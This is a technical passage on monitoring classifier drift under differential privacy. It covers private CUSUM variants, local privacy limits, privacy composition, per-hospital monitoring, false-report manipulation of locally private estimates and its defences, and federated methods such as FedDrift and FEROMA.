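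1. The operator calculates the sensitivity Δ, the largest possible difference between ℓ(x) and ℓ(y) for any two observations x and y. For the phones, it is 0.470 + 0.032, or 0.502.
2. The detector draws one random number W from a Laplace distribution with scale 2Δ/ε and adds it to the threshold b. It keeps this noisy threshold secret and uses it for the whole run.
3. For each new observation, the detector updates Sₜ exactly as in ordinary CUSUM.
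4. It draws a fresh Laplace number Zₜ with the same scale and checks whether Sₜ + Zₜ is at least b + W.
5. If not, it discards Zₜ and waits for the next observation. If so, it stops and announces a change.

The noise doesn't accumulate, because each Zₜ is used in only one comparison and is never added to the score. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1, where it is about as large as the threshold of ordinary CUSUM.

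The guarantee applies to the time of the alarm, meaning that changing one observation alters the probability of an alarm at any given moment by a factor of at most e^ε. A single ε covers an unlimited number of comparisons, partly because a changed observation has a limited effect on later scores. It moves the score by at most Δ when it arrives. After that, the same amounts are added to the original and changed scores, and the reset to zero can only bring them closer together.

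The other reason is that the scores before an alarm matter only through their maximum. An alarm at time n means that the nth noisy score was the first to reach the noisy threshold, so the maximum of the earlier noisy scores was below it. Changing one observation moves that maximum by at most Δ. Shifting W by at most Δ cancels this effect, and shifting Zₙ by at most Δ cancels the remaining effect on the last comparison. With noise of scale 2Δ/ε, each shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change it by a factor of at most e^ε.

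The 2018 online method of Cummings and colleagues used noise with scales 4Δ/ε and 8Δ/ε. Xie and Zhang's DP-CUSUM can use less noise, partly because a changed observation pushes all later CUSUM scores in the same direction. The older method also uses some of its privacy budget to estimate when the change happened, which DP-CUSUM doesn't report.

### The price in delay

Noise causes false alarms of its own, so DP-CUSUM may need a higher threshold. If nothing has changed, the chance that the CUSUM score is at or above b at a given moment is at most e^(−b). The chance that the noise Zₜ alone exceeds b is ½·e^(−bε/(2Δ)). When ε is below 2Δ, the second probability falls more slowly as b rises, and the threshold has to grow to compensate. Xie and Zhang express this with the factor

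h = min(ε/(2Δ), 1)

and show that the delay is at most about ln γ / (h·I) for large γ. For the phones, 2Δ is 1.004, so privacy costs almost nothing at ε = 1 and roughly a factor of ten at ε = 0.1.

Under local privacy, the coordinator runs ordinary CUSUM on the phones' randomised bits. At ε = 1, the randomisation reduces I from 0.0081 to 0.00046.

| Arrangement | Leading term of the delay, in outputs | Time at 10,000 outputs a week |
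|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,710 | 1.2 days |
| Central noise, ε = 1 | 1,717 | 1.2 days |
| Central noise, ε = 0.1 | 17,200 | 12 days |
| Local privacy, ε = 1 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |

These figures leave out terms that are large in this example. For a finite threshold, Xie and Zhang prove that

average run length ≥ e^(hb − 2) / (4(b + 1)²)

At ε = 1, this formula requires a threshold b of about 23.7, rather than 13.8, to guarantee a run length of one million. Rising by 0.0081 per output, the score takes about 2,930 outputs to reach 23.7. The formula is conservative. A step in its proof gives a tighter bound for ε ≤ 2Δ, which lowers the threshold to about 19.6, and an operator could probably find a still lower one by simulation.

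The finite bound on the delay is looser still:

delay ≤ b/I + (4Δ / (I^(3/2)·ε))·√b + C

where C doesn't depend on b. With b = 23.7 and ε = 1, the second term alone is about 13,500 outputs. The first term becomes the larger one only when b exceeds about 500, which corresponds to absurdly long run lengths. The figure of 1,717 is therefore not a guarantee for the phone example.

The real delay is probably much closer to the first term than the bound suggests. Xie and Zhang ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with the mean of the data shifting by 0.2 or 0.5. When ε was at least 2Δ, the delays were close to those of ordinary CUSUM. They grew as ε fell, especially at long run lengths. The 2018 method, with a window of 700 observations, was substantially slower at every privacy level they tried.

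For a large fleet, the delay in outputs hardly matters. The detector can use batch totals instead of individual yes-or-no reports, because each batch changes the score by 0.502 times the number of corrections minus 0.032 times the number of outputs. In a week with 10,000 outputs, 500 corrections lower the score by 70, and 800 raise it by 81. At ε = 0.1, the finite formula gives a threshold of about 185 for a run length of 100 weekly batches, and the score would pass it in the third week after the change. As with other central noise, a trusted coordinator or an enclave has to handle the exact totals.

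Small groups must wait much longer. Ten hospitals that together confirm 300 diagnoses a month would need nearly six months to gather 1,710 diagnoses and nearly five years to gather 17,200. These counts assume that the hospitals' error rate rises from 5% to 8%, like the phones' correction rate.

### Several streams

Pooling the hospitals' data can hide a change that affects only one of them. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the pooled rate rises only to 5.3%, below the 6.4% at which the pooled score would start to climb.

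Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, keep a separate CUSUM score for each stream and add the scores together. Their method, DP-SUM-CUSUM, then adds noise to this total and to the threshold. It assumes that the affected streams all change at the same moment, but it doesn't need to know which or how many they are. One changed observation affects only one stream's score, so the noise has scale 2Δ/ε however many streams there are, where Δ is the largest sensitivity of any stream. The leading term of the delay is

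ln γ / (h·I_total)

where I_total is the sum of I over the affected streams. If all ten hospitals change, the leading term is a tenth as long as for one hospital, about 172 time steps at ε = 1, with one observation from each hospital per step.

The threshold, however, has to grow with the number of streams. No stream's score can be negative, so even when nothing has changed the scores add up to a positive total, and the threshold has to lie well above it. For K streams, the guarantee is

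average run length ≥ (1/16) · e^(hb − (K+1)) · ((K+1)/(b+K+1))^(K+1)

For ten hospitals and a run length of one million steps, the threshold must be about 46. The total would then reach it in about 570 steps if all ten hospitals changed, and in about 5,700 if only one did.

For a million phones, each with its own stream, the formula requires a threshold above two million. Even if every phone's stream changed, each phone would have to supply about 270 outputs, which would take about 13 weeks at 20 a week. A single pooled stream would need only a few thousand outputs from the whole fleet. The method therefore suits a few organisations better than a fleet of phones, at least when the operator sets the threshold from this formula. Zhang and colleagues leave the case where only a small group of many streams changes to future work.

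Tests of the method used five artificial streams, with 10,000 runs per setting. In the simulation with bounded data, detection delays at ε = 0.2 and 0.4 were slightly longer than without privacy. The other simulation used normally distributed data and capped ℓ(x), which has no upper or lower limit for such data. The results at larger ε remained close to those without privacy.

The researchers also used a public dataset of network traffic from nine household devices, including doorbells, thermostats and security cameras, that malware had taken over. They reduced 115 traffic measurements per device to five and fitted normal distributions to earlier harmless traffic and attacks of the same kind. At ε = 1, the score crossed the threshold shortly after the attack began. This was a single run, with no average detection delay or false-alarm rate reported. The detector also relied on prior knowledge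 of what the attack would look like, which is seldom available for drift.

For unbounded data, Xie and Zhang replace Δ with a limit that typical observations rarely exceed, and let the privacy guarantee fail with probability δ. Their simulations set δ = 0.1, which is far too high for real users. The guarantee also assumes that the protected observation comes from f₀ or f₁, so it may not hold for a person with very unusual data. Capping ℓ(x), as Zhang and colleagues do, protects every possible value.

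### When the new distribution is unknown

Not knowing f₁, the distribution after the change, is a minor problem for a correction rate, because the operator can pick the smallest rise that matters. A classifier's confidence scores or losses can change in many more ways, so f₁ is harder to specify. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the distribution before or after the change.

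1. The detector keeps the latest n values and splits them into an older and a newer half.
2. It compares every older value with every newer one and calculates U, the share of pairs in which the older value is larger. This is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which averages 0.5 if nothing has changed.
3. It adds noise to U and to a threshold, and compares the two.
4. After an alarm, it waits for some more data and uses the second half of its privacy budget to estimate when the change happened.

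Only the order of the values matters, so changing one value, however extreme, moves U by at most 2/n. The noise therefore shrinks as the window grows.

Guaranteeing detection can require a long window, especially for correction reports, where most pairs are ties. If the detector breaks ties at random, the rise from 5% to 8% moves U only from 0.5 to 0.485. Cummings and colleagues give a condition under which some threshold avoids both false alarms and misses. With a million outputs before the change, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the condition requires a window of about 540,000 outputs. It would still require about 390,000 without any privacy noise, so most of the length comes from using cautious bounds and not assuming a specific distribution after the change. A change that moves U by 0.1 would need about 28,000. Shorter windows may work in practice, since the condition is sufficient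 but not necessary.

There is little evidence from real data. Cummings and colleagues tested the part of the method that estimates when a change happened, using 200 seconds of stock prices with a visible drop. They treated the non-private method's estimate as the truth, so the experiment shows that the private estimate stays close to the non-private one, but not that either is correct.

All these methods assume a sudden switch between two stable states, but drift is often gradual. Cummings and colleagues handle a quantity that follows a straight line whose slope suddenly changes by subtracting each odd-numbered observation from the next one. The differences have one average before the slope changes and another after it, so the same detector applies. In their simulation, the slope jumped from 0 to 5 per observation, while the random variation had a standard deviation of only 1. A correction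 rate that rises slowly over months changes very little from one output to the next, so this approach would have great difficulty detecting the drift.

### How much delay local privacy requires

At ε = 0.1, local privacy would increase the leading term of the phones' delay to about 3.1 million outputs, about 100 times its value at ε = 1. At 10,000 outputs a week, that is about six years.

No better way of randomising can avoid this growth. Berrett and Yu (2021), in *Locally private online change point detection*, proved that when the average of a bounded quantity changes by κ, the expected delay under local privacy in the hardest cases is at least

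c · σ² · ln(1/p) / (κ²·ε²)

where σ measures the spread of the data, p is the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, and c is a constant. Halving ε therefore quadruples the minimum delay, and so does halving the size of the change. The limit holds even if each phone can choose how to randomise after seeing the reports of earlier phones. A simple method in which each phone adds Laplace noise to its own value comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit on ε and κ.

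Their criterion for false alarms is stricter than requiring a minimum average run length. It limits the chance that a detector ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, so the threshold has to rise slowly over time.

Berrett and Yu also studied a form of concept drift in which the distribution of the inputs stays the same but the average response to a given input changes. Each participant reports the region of the input space its data falls in and the response, with noise added to both. With d input features and a largest change of κ in the average response, the detection delay grows as 1/κ^(2+d) without privacy and as 1/(κ^(2+2d)·ε²) with it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the delay for a change of 0.1 with one feature is 1,000 observations without privacy and 10,000 with local ε = 1. With three features, it is 100,000 and 100 million. These are worst cases, in which the change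 affects only a small region of the inputs. An operator who suspects a particular kind of message can avoid much of this delay by monitoring only that kind.

In their simulations, Berrett and Yu set the threshold by shuffling a privatised sample from before the change 1,000 times and choosing the lowest threshold that kept false alarms below 10%. An operator could do the same with reports from a stable period, without any further loss of privacy. The method assumes that observations are independent. Berrett and Yu leave open how to protect data that is correlated over time, where later reports would reveal more about earlier ones.

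After an alarm, the coordinator may want to know when the change began. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (Yadav, Cadir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for a stored record that contains exactly one change between two known distributions. It estimates the time of the change by choosing the one that makes the observed data most likely. For the phones without privacy, the 2018 guarantee of Cummings and colleagues places this estimate within about 55,000 outputs of the true change with 95% probability. The 2026 analysis tightens this bound to about 2,000 outputs. For reports randomised at ε = 1, it gives a bound of about 32,000, or three weeks of reports.

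They also prove that local privacy multiplies the number of observations by a factor of order 1/tanh²(ε/2), which is about 4/ε² for small ε. The constants depend on the distributions. For the phones at ε = 1, the bounds allow any factor from 2.3 to 39. The best form of report also depends on ε. At small ε, a phone should reduce its data to one yes-or-no answer about whether the observation is more typical of the time before or after the change, and then randomise that answer. At large ε, it should report a more detailed category. In simulations with 2,000 artificial observations, the yes-or-no version located the change better at small ε, and the detailed version did at large ε.

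### How repeated reports use up privacy

DP-CUSUM can make any number of comparisons within a single privacy budget of ε because it publishes only the alarm. Each published value of the noisy score Sₜ + Zₜ would add ε/2 to the privacy loss, so a dashboard that charted 1,000 of them would add 500ε.

The guarantee also covers only one output, so it weakens to 52ε for a user whose phone reports one a week for a year. To protect the whole year at ε = 1, the detector would have to run at ε = 1/52 per output. The leading term of the delay would then be about 89,000 outputs, or nine weeks instead of just over a day.

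If the operator publishes a new correction rate every week, the privacy losses add up in the same way, by basic composition. A year of weekly releases at ε = 0.1 each gives a total privacy loss of 52 × 0.1 = 5.2. This raises the limit on how certain an observer can be about a user's data from 52% after one release to more than 99% after 52. A tighter composition rule, which allows a failure probability of δ = 10⁻⁶, reduces the total only to about 4.3.

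Most of these releases would show little change. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Stream Monitoring* (Friedman, Sharfman and colleagues, 2014) reduces the number of reports by giving each participant a safe zone, a range within which its data can move without a report. Suppose three hospitals of equal size last reported error rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, and the coordinator wants an alarm if their average exceeds 7%. The average starts at 5%, so each hospital can stay silent until its own rate has risen by more than 2 percentage points. As long as all three are silent, the average cannot exceed 7%. When a hospital leaves its zone, the coordinator collects new values and sets new zones.

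A hospital's silence still reveals that its rate is within its zone, so the hospital adds noise to the check. As with DP-CUSUM, a series of silent checks can share one part of the privacy budget, and the hospital uses more only when it has to report. Because of the noise, the coordinator can no longer be certain that a silent hospital's rate is within its zone. Safe zones also work poorly for single phones. With 20 messages a week, one extra correction raises a phone's rate by 5 percentage points, so the rate would keep leaving any narrow zone by chance.

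*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Roth and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which participants vote on whether a published estimate needs an update. Each phone compares its recent data with the current estimate and sends a randomised yes or no. The phones all use more of their privacy budget on a new estimate only if enough of them vote yes. The privacy loss therefore depends on how often the data changes rather than on how many weeks pass.

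Suppose a phone votes yes when its user has corrected at least four of the week's 20 outputs. This happens in 1.6% of weeks at the old correction rate and in 7% at the new one. The phone applies randomised response to each vote at ε = 0.1. After four yes votes in a year, counted before randomisation, it votes as if it had seen no change. Any two possible versions of a user's data for the year then produce different votes before randomisation in at most eight weeks, so the total privacy loss for the year is at most ε = 0.8 instead of 5.2.

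This saving requires many phones. After randomisation, the rise from 1.6% to 7% increases the share of yes votes by only 0.27 percentage points. The standard error of that share is 0.16 points with 100,000 phones and 0.05 with a million, so getting a reliable result within one week takes several hundred thousand phones or more. The saving also disappears if users' habits change every few weeks, because each successful vote leads to another round of reports.

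## Small groups, changing participation and false reports

Most of the detectors described so far track one number for a whole population. That number can stay almost constant while the classifier fails for a small group. It can also change when nobody's data has changed, because different people are reporting or some reports are false.

### Local changes that vanish in the average

Suppose 2% of phones are set to one regional language. Their messages shift by a total variation distance of 0.30, while everyone else's stay the same. If w is the group's share of the reports, and P and Q are its distributions before and after, the pooled distribution changes by w(Q − P). The pooled distance is therefore at most

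0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

The overall shift is smaller if the affected phones change in different directions, because some of the changes then cancel. With four message categories, two samples of 10,000 phones differ by 0.009 on average by chance. A jump in this group's correction rate from 5% to 35% would likewise raise the overall rate only to 5.6%.

*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from satellite images of buildings and land use, taken in five world regions over 16 years. The mix of building types changed quickly in Africa, with fewer places of worship and more single-family houses, but slowly worldwide. After a large shift in 2014, a model trained on the global data correctly classified 48% of the African images and 66% of the others.

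Splitting the reports into groups restores the full distance of 0.30 within the affected group, but each group has fewer reports to average out the noise. Under randomised response at ε = 1, the estimated correction rate for 500 phones has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 8% can't be detected reliably. If a trusted coordinator instead adds noise once to the group's total, the standard error is about 1 point.

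Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. If 100,000 phones form 200 groups of 500, and each group's test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator can expect ten false alarms a week. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the operator must lower each test's rate to 0.025%. A group's correction rate then has to rise by about 19 percentage points under local privacy, or about 5 with central noise, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. DP-SUM-CUSUM avoids separate tests, but its threshold also grows with the number of groups.

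Splitting users into groups does not weaken the privacy guarantee if each phone belongs to exactly one fixed group, because each user's report then affects only one total. But if the operator publishes separate totals by language, region and app version, each report counts three times and ε triples. Under local privacy, a phone can attach these labels to a single randomised answer, and the coordinator can regroup the answers any number of times. The labels are then unprotected, however, and a rare combination of them may identify the user.

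### Monitoring across hospitals

Hospitals are few, and they differ from one another. In *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) give the example of a children's hospital, a rural clinic and a city teaching hospital, which see different patients and use different equipment. Performance can look stable overall while falling at the rural clinic, so they recommend checking each site separately for drift. Their paper is a literature review without experiments, but others have measured how much separate checks help.

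Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated four sites that use the same model. The model predicts from a magnetic resonance image whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a patient's breast cancer. The researchers added artificial drift to the model's output probabilities, then compared each new batch with a reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a 5% threshold. One scheme pooled all four sites, and the others gave each site its own monitor.

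| Scheme | Drifted batches detected | False alarms in batches without drift | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled | 55% | 7% | 0.671 |
| Separate monitors, shared reference | 90% | 35% | 0.723 |
| Separate monitors, each site's own reference | 86% | 14% | 0.774 |
| Separate monitors, first batch in use as reference | 66% | 20% | 0.685 |
| Separate monitors, adaptive reference | 82% | 21% | 0.743 |

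The F1 score combines the share of drifted batches that a scheme detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. Pooling missed almost half of the drifted batches. The shared reference caused many false alarms, probably because a site that always differs from the average looks as if it has drifted. The adaptive reference starts from the shared one and gradually mixes in the site's own recent outputs while the test detects no drift. It suits a site with no history, although drift too slow for the test to detect could become part of the reference.

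Using separate monitors makes a false alarm at one or more sites more likely, which the F1 score does not show. If each of four sites has a 14% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, at least one site will raise a false alarm in about 44% of rounds. Rafael-Palou and colleagues also count how many sites raise an alarm at once, which helps to separate a local fault from a common cause. Adding Laplace noise could make that count private. If each patient attends only one hospital, replacing one patient's record with another at the same hospital changes the count by at most 1, so the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4. With ten hospitals, the noisy count could distinguish one alarm from eight, but not one from two.

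The simulation used only about 300 test patients, and one site's reference contained only 11. The standard deviation of the F1 scores between runs was 0.15 for pooling and 0.19 for separate references, which is larger than the gap of 0.10 between the two schemes. The researchers added no privacy noise.

A much larger study of real changes, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), analysed the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Its model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor applied a maximum mean discrepancy test to the model's outputs, so it needed no labels.

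At one of the seven hospitals, the monitor detected shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These shifts reduced the model's accuracy for some groups of patients. For those with respiratory disease, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, fell by 0.12. But the monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive version in 2015, so a change in equipment does not always affect the model.

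A long time window can dilute a shift, as happened with data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. When they used a window of the latest 14 days, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Like smaller groups, shorter windows contain fewer patients, so chance affects the results more.

The Toronto study was retrospective and used records that the hospitals had already gathered in one database, without differential privacy. Adding noise for privacy might not have seriously hindered the study, since the private permutation test described earlier needs little noise for samples of 1,000 records at ε = 1. However, that guarantee protects only a single record, rather than everything a patient contributes.

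Two other projects come closer to daily use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, was monitoring the inputs of a deployed model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, but the test had too little weight in the model for the shift to matter much. The case also involved only one organisation, monitoring its own data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a platform for radiology AI at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. Each site processed its data locally, and the platform tracked the inputs, the AI's outputs and how often clinicians agreed with them. The study concluded that such monitoring is feasible in simulated clinical environments. None of these projects tested a differentially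 private monitor on real drift at several hospitals.

### When different people report

Suppose users of new phones correct 4% of outputs and users of old phones correct 12%, and neither rate changes. When old phones send 20% of the reports, the pooled rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%. When they send 40%, it is 7.2%. The operator sees a rise of 1.6 points, although the classifier works as well as before for each group. Moving the collection from morning to night could have this effect if old phones make up a larger share of the phones connected at night.

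Reweighting removes the false rise. The coordinator estimates the rate c_g in each group g and combines the estimates using fixed weights w_g, such as the groups' shares in the reference period:

reweighted rate = sum of w_g · c_g over all groups

With weights of 80% and 20%, the result is 5.6% in both periods. With 10,000 reports under local privacy at ε = 1, the weighting raises the standard error only from 1.0 to 1.1 points. The increase is larger when a large group almost stops reporting. If new phones sent only 1,000 of the 10,000 reports, those 1,000 would still have a weight of 80%, and the standard error would be 2.5 points.

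If old phones become more common among users overall, and not just among those who report, the classifier's average performance gets worse, and fixed weights can hide this. The operator should therefore look at both the weighted and unweighted rates. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the phones report, not for differences between participants and non-participants within the same group.

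A fixed panel collects reports from the same phones every week, so new arrivals can't change the result. But members leave, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. The panel also becomes less typical of the service's users as new ones join, and each member's privacy losses add up from week to week. A rotating panel is a compromise in which, for example, a tenth of the members leave each week and new ones replace them. Each phone then reports for ten weeks, for a total privacy loss of 10 at a weekly ε of 1, and the coordinator can compare successive weeks using the 90% of members who appear in both.

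Opt-in samples are harder to adjust. Suppose a tenth of users are frequent correctors, who correct 14% of outputs, and the rest correct 4%, so the true average is 5%. If 20% of the frequent correctors and 10% of the others agree to take part, the measured rate is 5.8%. This bias doesn't interfere with detecting drift as long as it stays constant. But if a new consent screen raises participation among frequent correctors to 40%, the measured rate rises to 7.1% without any drift. An opt-in monitor also misses any change that affects only people who declined, however many others take part.

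When the contributors are hospitals, a single departure can noticeably change the average. If nine of ten equally large hospitals have error rates of 4% and the tenth has 12%, the average is 4.8%. If the tenth stops reporting, perhaps because the fault that causes its errors also disrupts its data system, the average improves to 4%. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend recording which institutions took part in each training round, along with each site's results. They also suggest pausing a site that repeatedly fails its checks. Pausing protects a shared model during training, but a monitor should keep collecting reports from the paused site because something is probably wrong there.

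### How local privacy magnifies false reports

A participant can lie in any system, but under local privacy each lie can do more damage. To estimate the correction rate from randomised answers, the coordinator has to magnify a small difference in the share of ones, and this magnifies false reports as well. Suppose a fraction f of the phones have no correction to report but always send 1, without randomising. The estimated rate then rises by

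f · e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

If 1% of phones do this, the estimate rises by 1.6 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 10.5 at ε = 0.1. Without randomisation, the same phones could add only 1 point.

The table shows how many of 100,000 phones an attacker must control to imitate a rise from 5% to 8%, or to hide a real one by always sending 0. In the second case, the attacker's phones are chosen at random.

| Reports | Phones needed to imitate the rise | Phones needed to hide the rise |
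|---|---|---|
| Exact bits, each checked to be 0 or 1 | 3,000 | 37,500 |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 1,900 | 4,500 |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.1 | 290 | 310 |

Without randomisation, a rise is difficult to hide because most phones have no correction to conceal. Under randomised response, an honest phone without a correction still sends many ones, so replacing these with zeros lowers the estimate.

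Steady false reporting affects a drift monitor less than a survey. If the same number of phones falsely send 1 every week, they raise the reference rate and the current rate equally, so the difference between the two is almost unaffected. To distort that difference, an attacker has to change the number of false reports. Small groups are especially vulnerable to this. In a group of 500 phones at ε = 1, about ten new false reporters are enough to imitate a 3-point rise.

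The problem isn't limited to randomised response. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, considered any locally private method in which each participant sends one message without seeing the others' messages. If an attacker controls m of n participants, they proved that no such method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

1/(ε√n) + m/(εn)

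when it estimates how common a yes-or-no property is. The first term is the usual price of local privacy, and the second is the effect of the attack. Lying about the data while following the protocol changes the true average by only about m/n.

The proof uses the fact that a participant can produce any locally private report about one bit by applying randomised response and then processing the result without looking at the bit again. An attack on randomised response therefore works against every other method too. In this attack, randomly chosen participants all answer "yes", which makes the collected answers look so much like honest answers from a population with a higher rate that no analysis can reliably tell the two situations apart. The explicit guarantee is weak, since the method is only shown to make a large error in one of the two situations with a probability of at least 1 in 78.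 The figures in the table don't depend on this constant.

False reports do more damage when each report can take many possible values. If participants each report one of d words, Cheu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls m of the n participants can distort the estimated distribution by about m√d/(εn), apart from a logarithmic factor. Controlling a fraction of about ε/√d of the participants is therefore enough to make the estimate useless, which is roughly 1% for 10,000 words at ε = 1. The most resistant methods compress each report to a single bit. The simplest method, in which each phone sends a randomised bit for every word, lets an attacker do about √d times more damage than those methods, or 100 times more in this example.

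### Defences against false reports

One defence is to make each phone prove that its report is well formed. Secure aggregation needs this because it hides individual numbers, so a phone could submit 3,000 instead of 0 or 1 without being noticed. Among 100,000 phones, that one report would imitate the entire rise from 5% to 8%. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a phone's number is in the permitted range without revealing the number. If each phone also adds a share of the privacy noise, the range has to allow for that noise. An enclave can check each number directly, so it doesn't need these proofs.

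A false 1 still passes a range check. Under randomised response, the check doesn't help at all, because both possible answers are valid and cheating changes only how the phone chooses between them. Cheu and colleagues point to earlier cryptographic protocols that force a participant to draw its random answer from the correct distribution. They also suggest attestation, in which the phone proves that it runs the approved software. Both methods remove the extra damage due to randomisation, but neither stops a user from falsely pressing the correction button. Attestation also fails if an attacker defeats the phone's hardware protection.

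Cheu and colleagues also recommend secure computation or shuffling, in which an intermediary mixes the reports so that nobody can link them to their senders. Each sender can then add less noise, and the coordinator doesn't have to scale up the result as much. Both methods bring the effect of a false report closer to what it would be in the central model, but users have to trust the cryptography or the intermediary.

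Limits on fake accounts make attacks harder. The operator can accept one report per verified device, for example by giving each device a single-use anonymous token. This stops one person from registering thousands of nonexistent phones, but it doesn't stop someone from renting or infecting real ones. At ε = 0.1, an attacker would need only 290 such devices. Strict verification may also exclude honest users with old or modified devices, which changes who takes part.

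Robust aggregation reduces the influence of extreme values. If nine hospitals report an error rate of 5% and one reports 20%, the mean is 6.5% but the median is 5%. The median resists a single false report, but it also hides a real problem at a single hospital. It is useless for one-bit reports from phones because it is just the more common answer. No formula can fix local privacy's vulnerability to false reports, since the proof by Cheu and colleagues applies to every way of analysing them. With secure aggregation, the coordinator can't discard individual outliers because it can't see individual reports. It can compare the totals of several groups, but each total then reveals more about the group's members.

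### Finding out which participants changed

An operator who sees a pooled alarm will want to know where the change occurred. Differential privacy limits how precisely anyone can answer. If the guarantee covers everything a participant contributes, then for any rule that flags a participant,

Pr(flag if its data drifted) ≤ e^ε · Pr(flag if its data did not drift)

At ε = 1, a rule that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged participants can flag at most 13.6% of the changed ones. This limit applies to every algorithm, so an operator who protects each phone user can locate a changed group but not a changed phone. Hospitals can instead protect each patient, which permits reliable detection of a change at one hospital but also lets others learn of the change.

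#### FedDrift

Jothimurugesan and colleagues designed FedDrift to train several models together when participants drift at different times. It works in four steps.

1. Each participant tests all the current models on its new data and records the lowest loss.
2. If this loss exceeds the lowest loss from the previous period by more than a threshold δ, the participant has drifted to something that no existing model handles well. It starts a model of its own.
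3. The server compares models by testing each one on the other's data. If neither model loses more than δ in this exchange, the server merges them.
4. Participants whose data fits an existing model join the group that uses it.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with ten participants and four labelling rules. In one run, FedDrift detected the first change at five of the six affected participants. Its average accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.3% for an ideal method given the correct groups and 83.0% for the best older method. On the satellite images, its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 58.9% for the best older method.

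FedDrift gives no formal privacy guarantee, and it sends a model trained by one participant to all the others, which Jothimurugesan and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy concern. They built it to train models and measured those models' accuracy, not the rate of false alarms. A monitor could also use the first two steps, with each hospital reporting only whether its loss had risen. This would require recent labels and enough cases at each hospital, and the threshold δ has no statistical guarantee.

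#### Private profiles in FEROMA

*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces FEROMA, in which each participant sends a short profile of its data instead of exchanging test results. A neural network converts the data into internal representations, which the participant reduces to ten numbers per example. The participant then calculates the mean and variance of each number, across all examples and within each class, and adds Laplace noise. For handwritten digits, the profile contains 220 numbers. The server compares the profile with those from the previous round and gives the participant a mixture of the models that learned from similar data.

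The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models on handwritten digits for moderate differences between participants.

| ε | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8% | 96.9% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 97.4% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 97.9% | 79.2% |
| No noise | 86.5% | 97.9% | 80.1% |

Noise reduced accuracy most under severe covariate shift, from 85.8% without noise to 57.8% at ε = 1. The main experiments used ε = 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

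The formal guarantee covers only one example in one profile. It doesn't cover the model updates that participants also send, and privacy losses add up over repeated rounds. The guarantee for a whole profile may also be weaker than ε, because Li and colleagues set the noise for each number in the profile separately, using the full ε each time. Replacing one example can change up to 60 of the 220 numbers: 20 overall statistics and 20 for each of two classes. By basic composition, the guarantee for the whole profile could be as weak as 60ε.

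FEROMA, too, is a training method. A monitor could compare a hospital's successive profiles and raise an alarm when they diverge, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often such alarms would be right. Without labels, a monitor cannot detect pure concept drift from the profile. Their concept-drift tests used 20 labelled examples per class to choose a model for each participant. Accuracy at moderate severity was 78% to 80%, compared with 89% when they assigned the correct model directly.

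FEROMA's advantage over FedDrift depends heavily on the data. FEROMA averaged 90.7% and FedDrift 57.0% across many kinds of artificial drift in handwritten digits. On unaltered chest X-rays divided by view, age and sex, the two were almost equal, at 72.4% and 72.3%.

They also argue that a dishonest participant has limited influence, because the server gives little weight to an unusual profile. This argument concerns protecting the shared model, and they did not test it against an attack. In monitoring, however, unusual profiles are the ones that deserve attention.

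#### A test based on model weights

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, propose a test for what they call client drift. A participant has client drift if its data differs significantly from the combined data of all the others. Each participant trains the same initial model on its own data, and the server compares the resulting weights. For participants i and j with weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the divergence is

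‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ / (½(‖wᵢ‖ + ‖wⱼ‖))

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A value of 0 means that the two models are identical. The server flags a participant whose divergence from the others exceeds a threshold, but the paper doesn't specify one.

The experiment used 50,000 synthetic cancer records to represent ten participants, one per country. The researchers saw no participant that stood out and concluded there was no client drift. Since they didn't introduce any drift, the experiment can't show whether the test would have detected it.

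The test has no formal privacy guarantee, because the server receives each participant's exact weights. The workflow adds noise during later training to protect against other participants, but this noise doesn't apply to the test, and the paper reports no value of ε.

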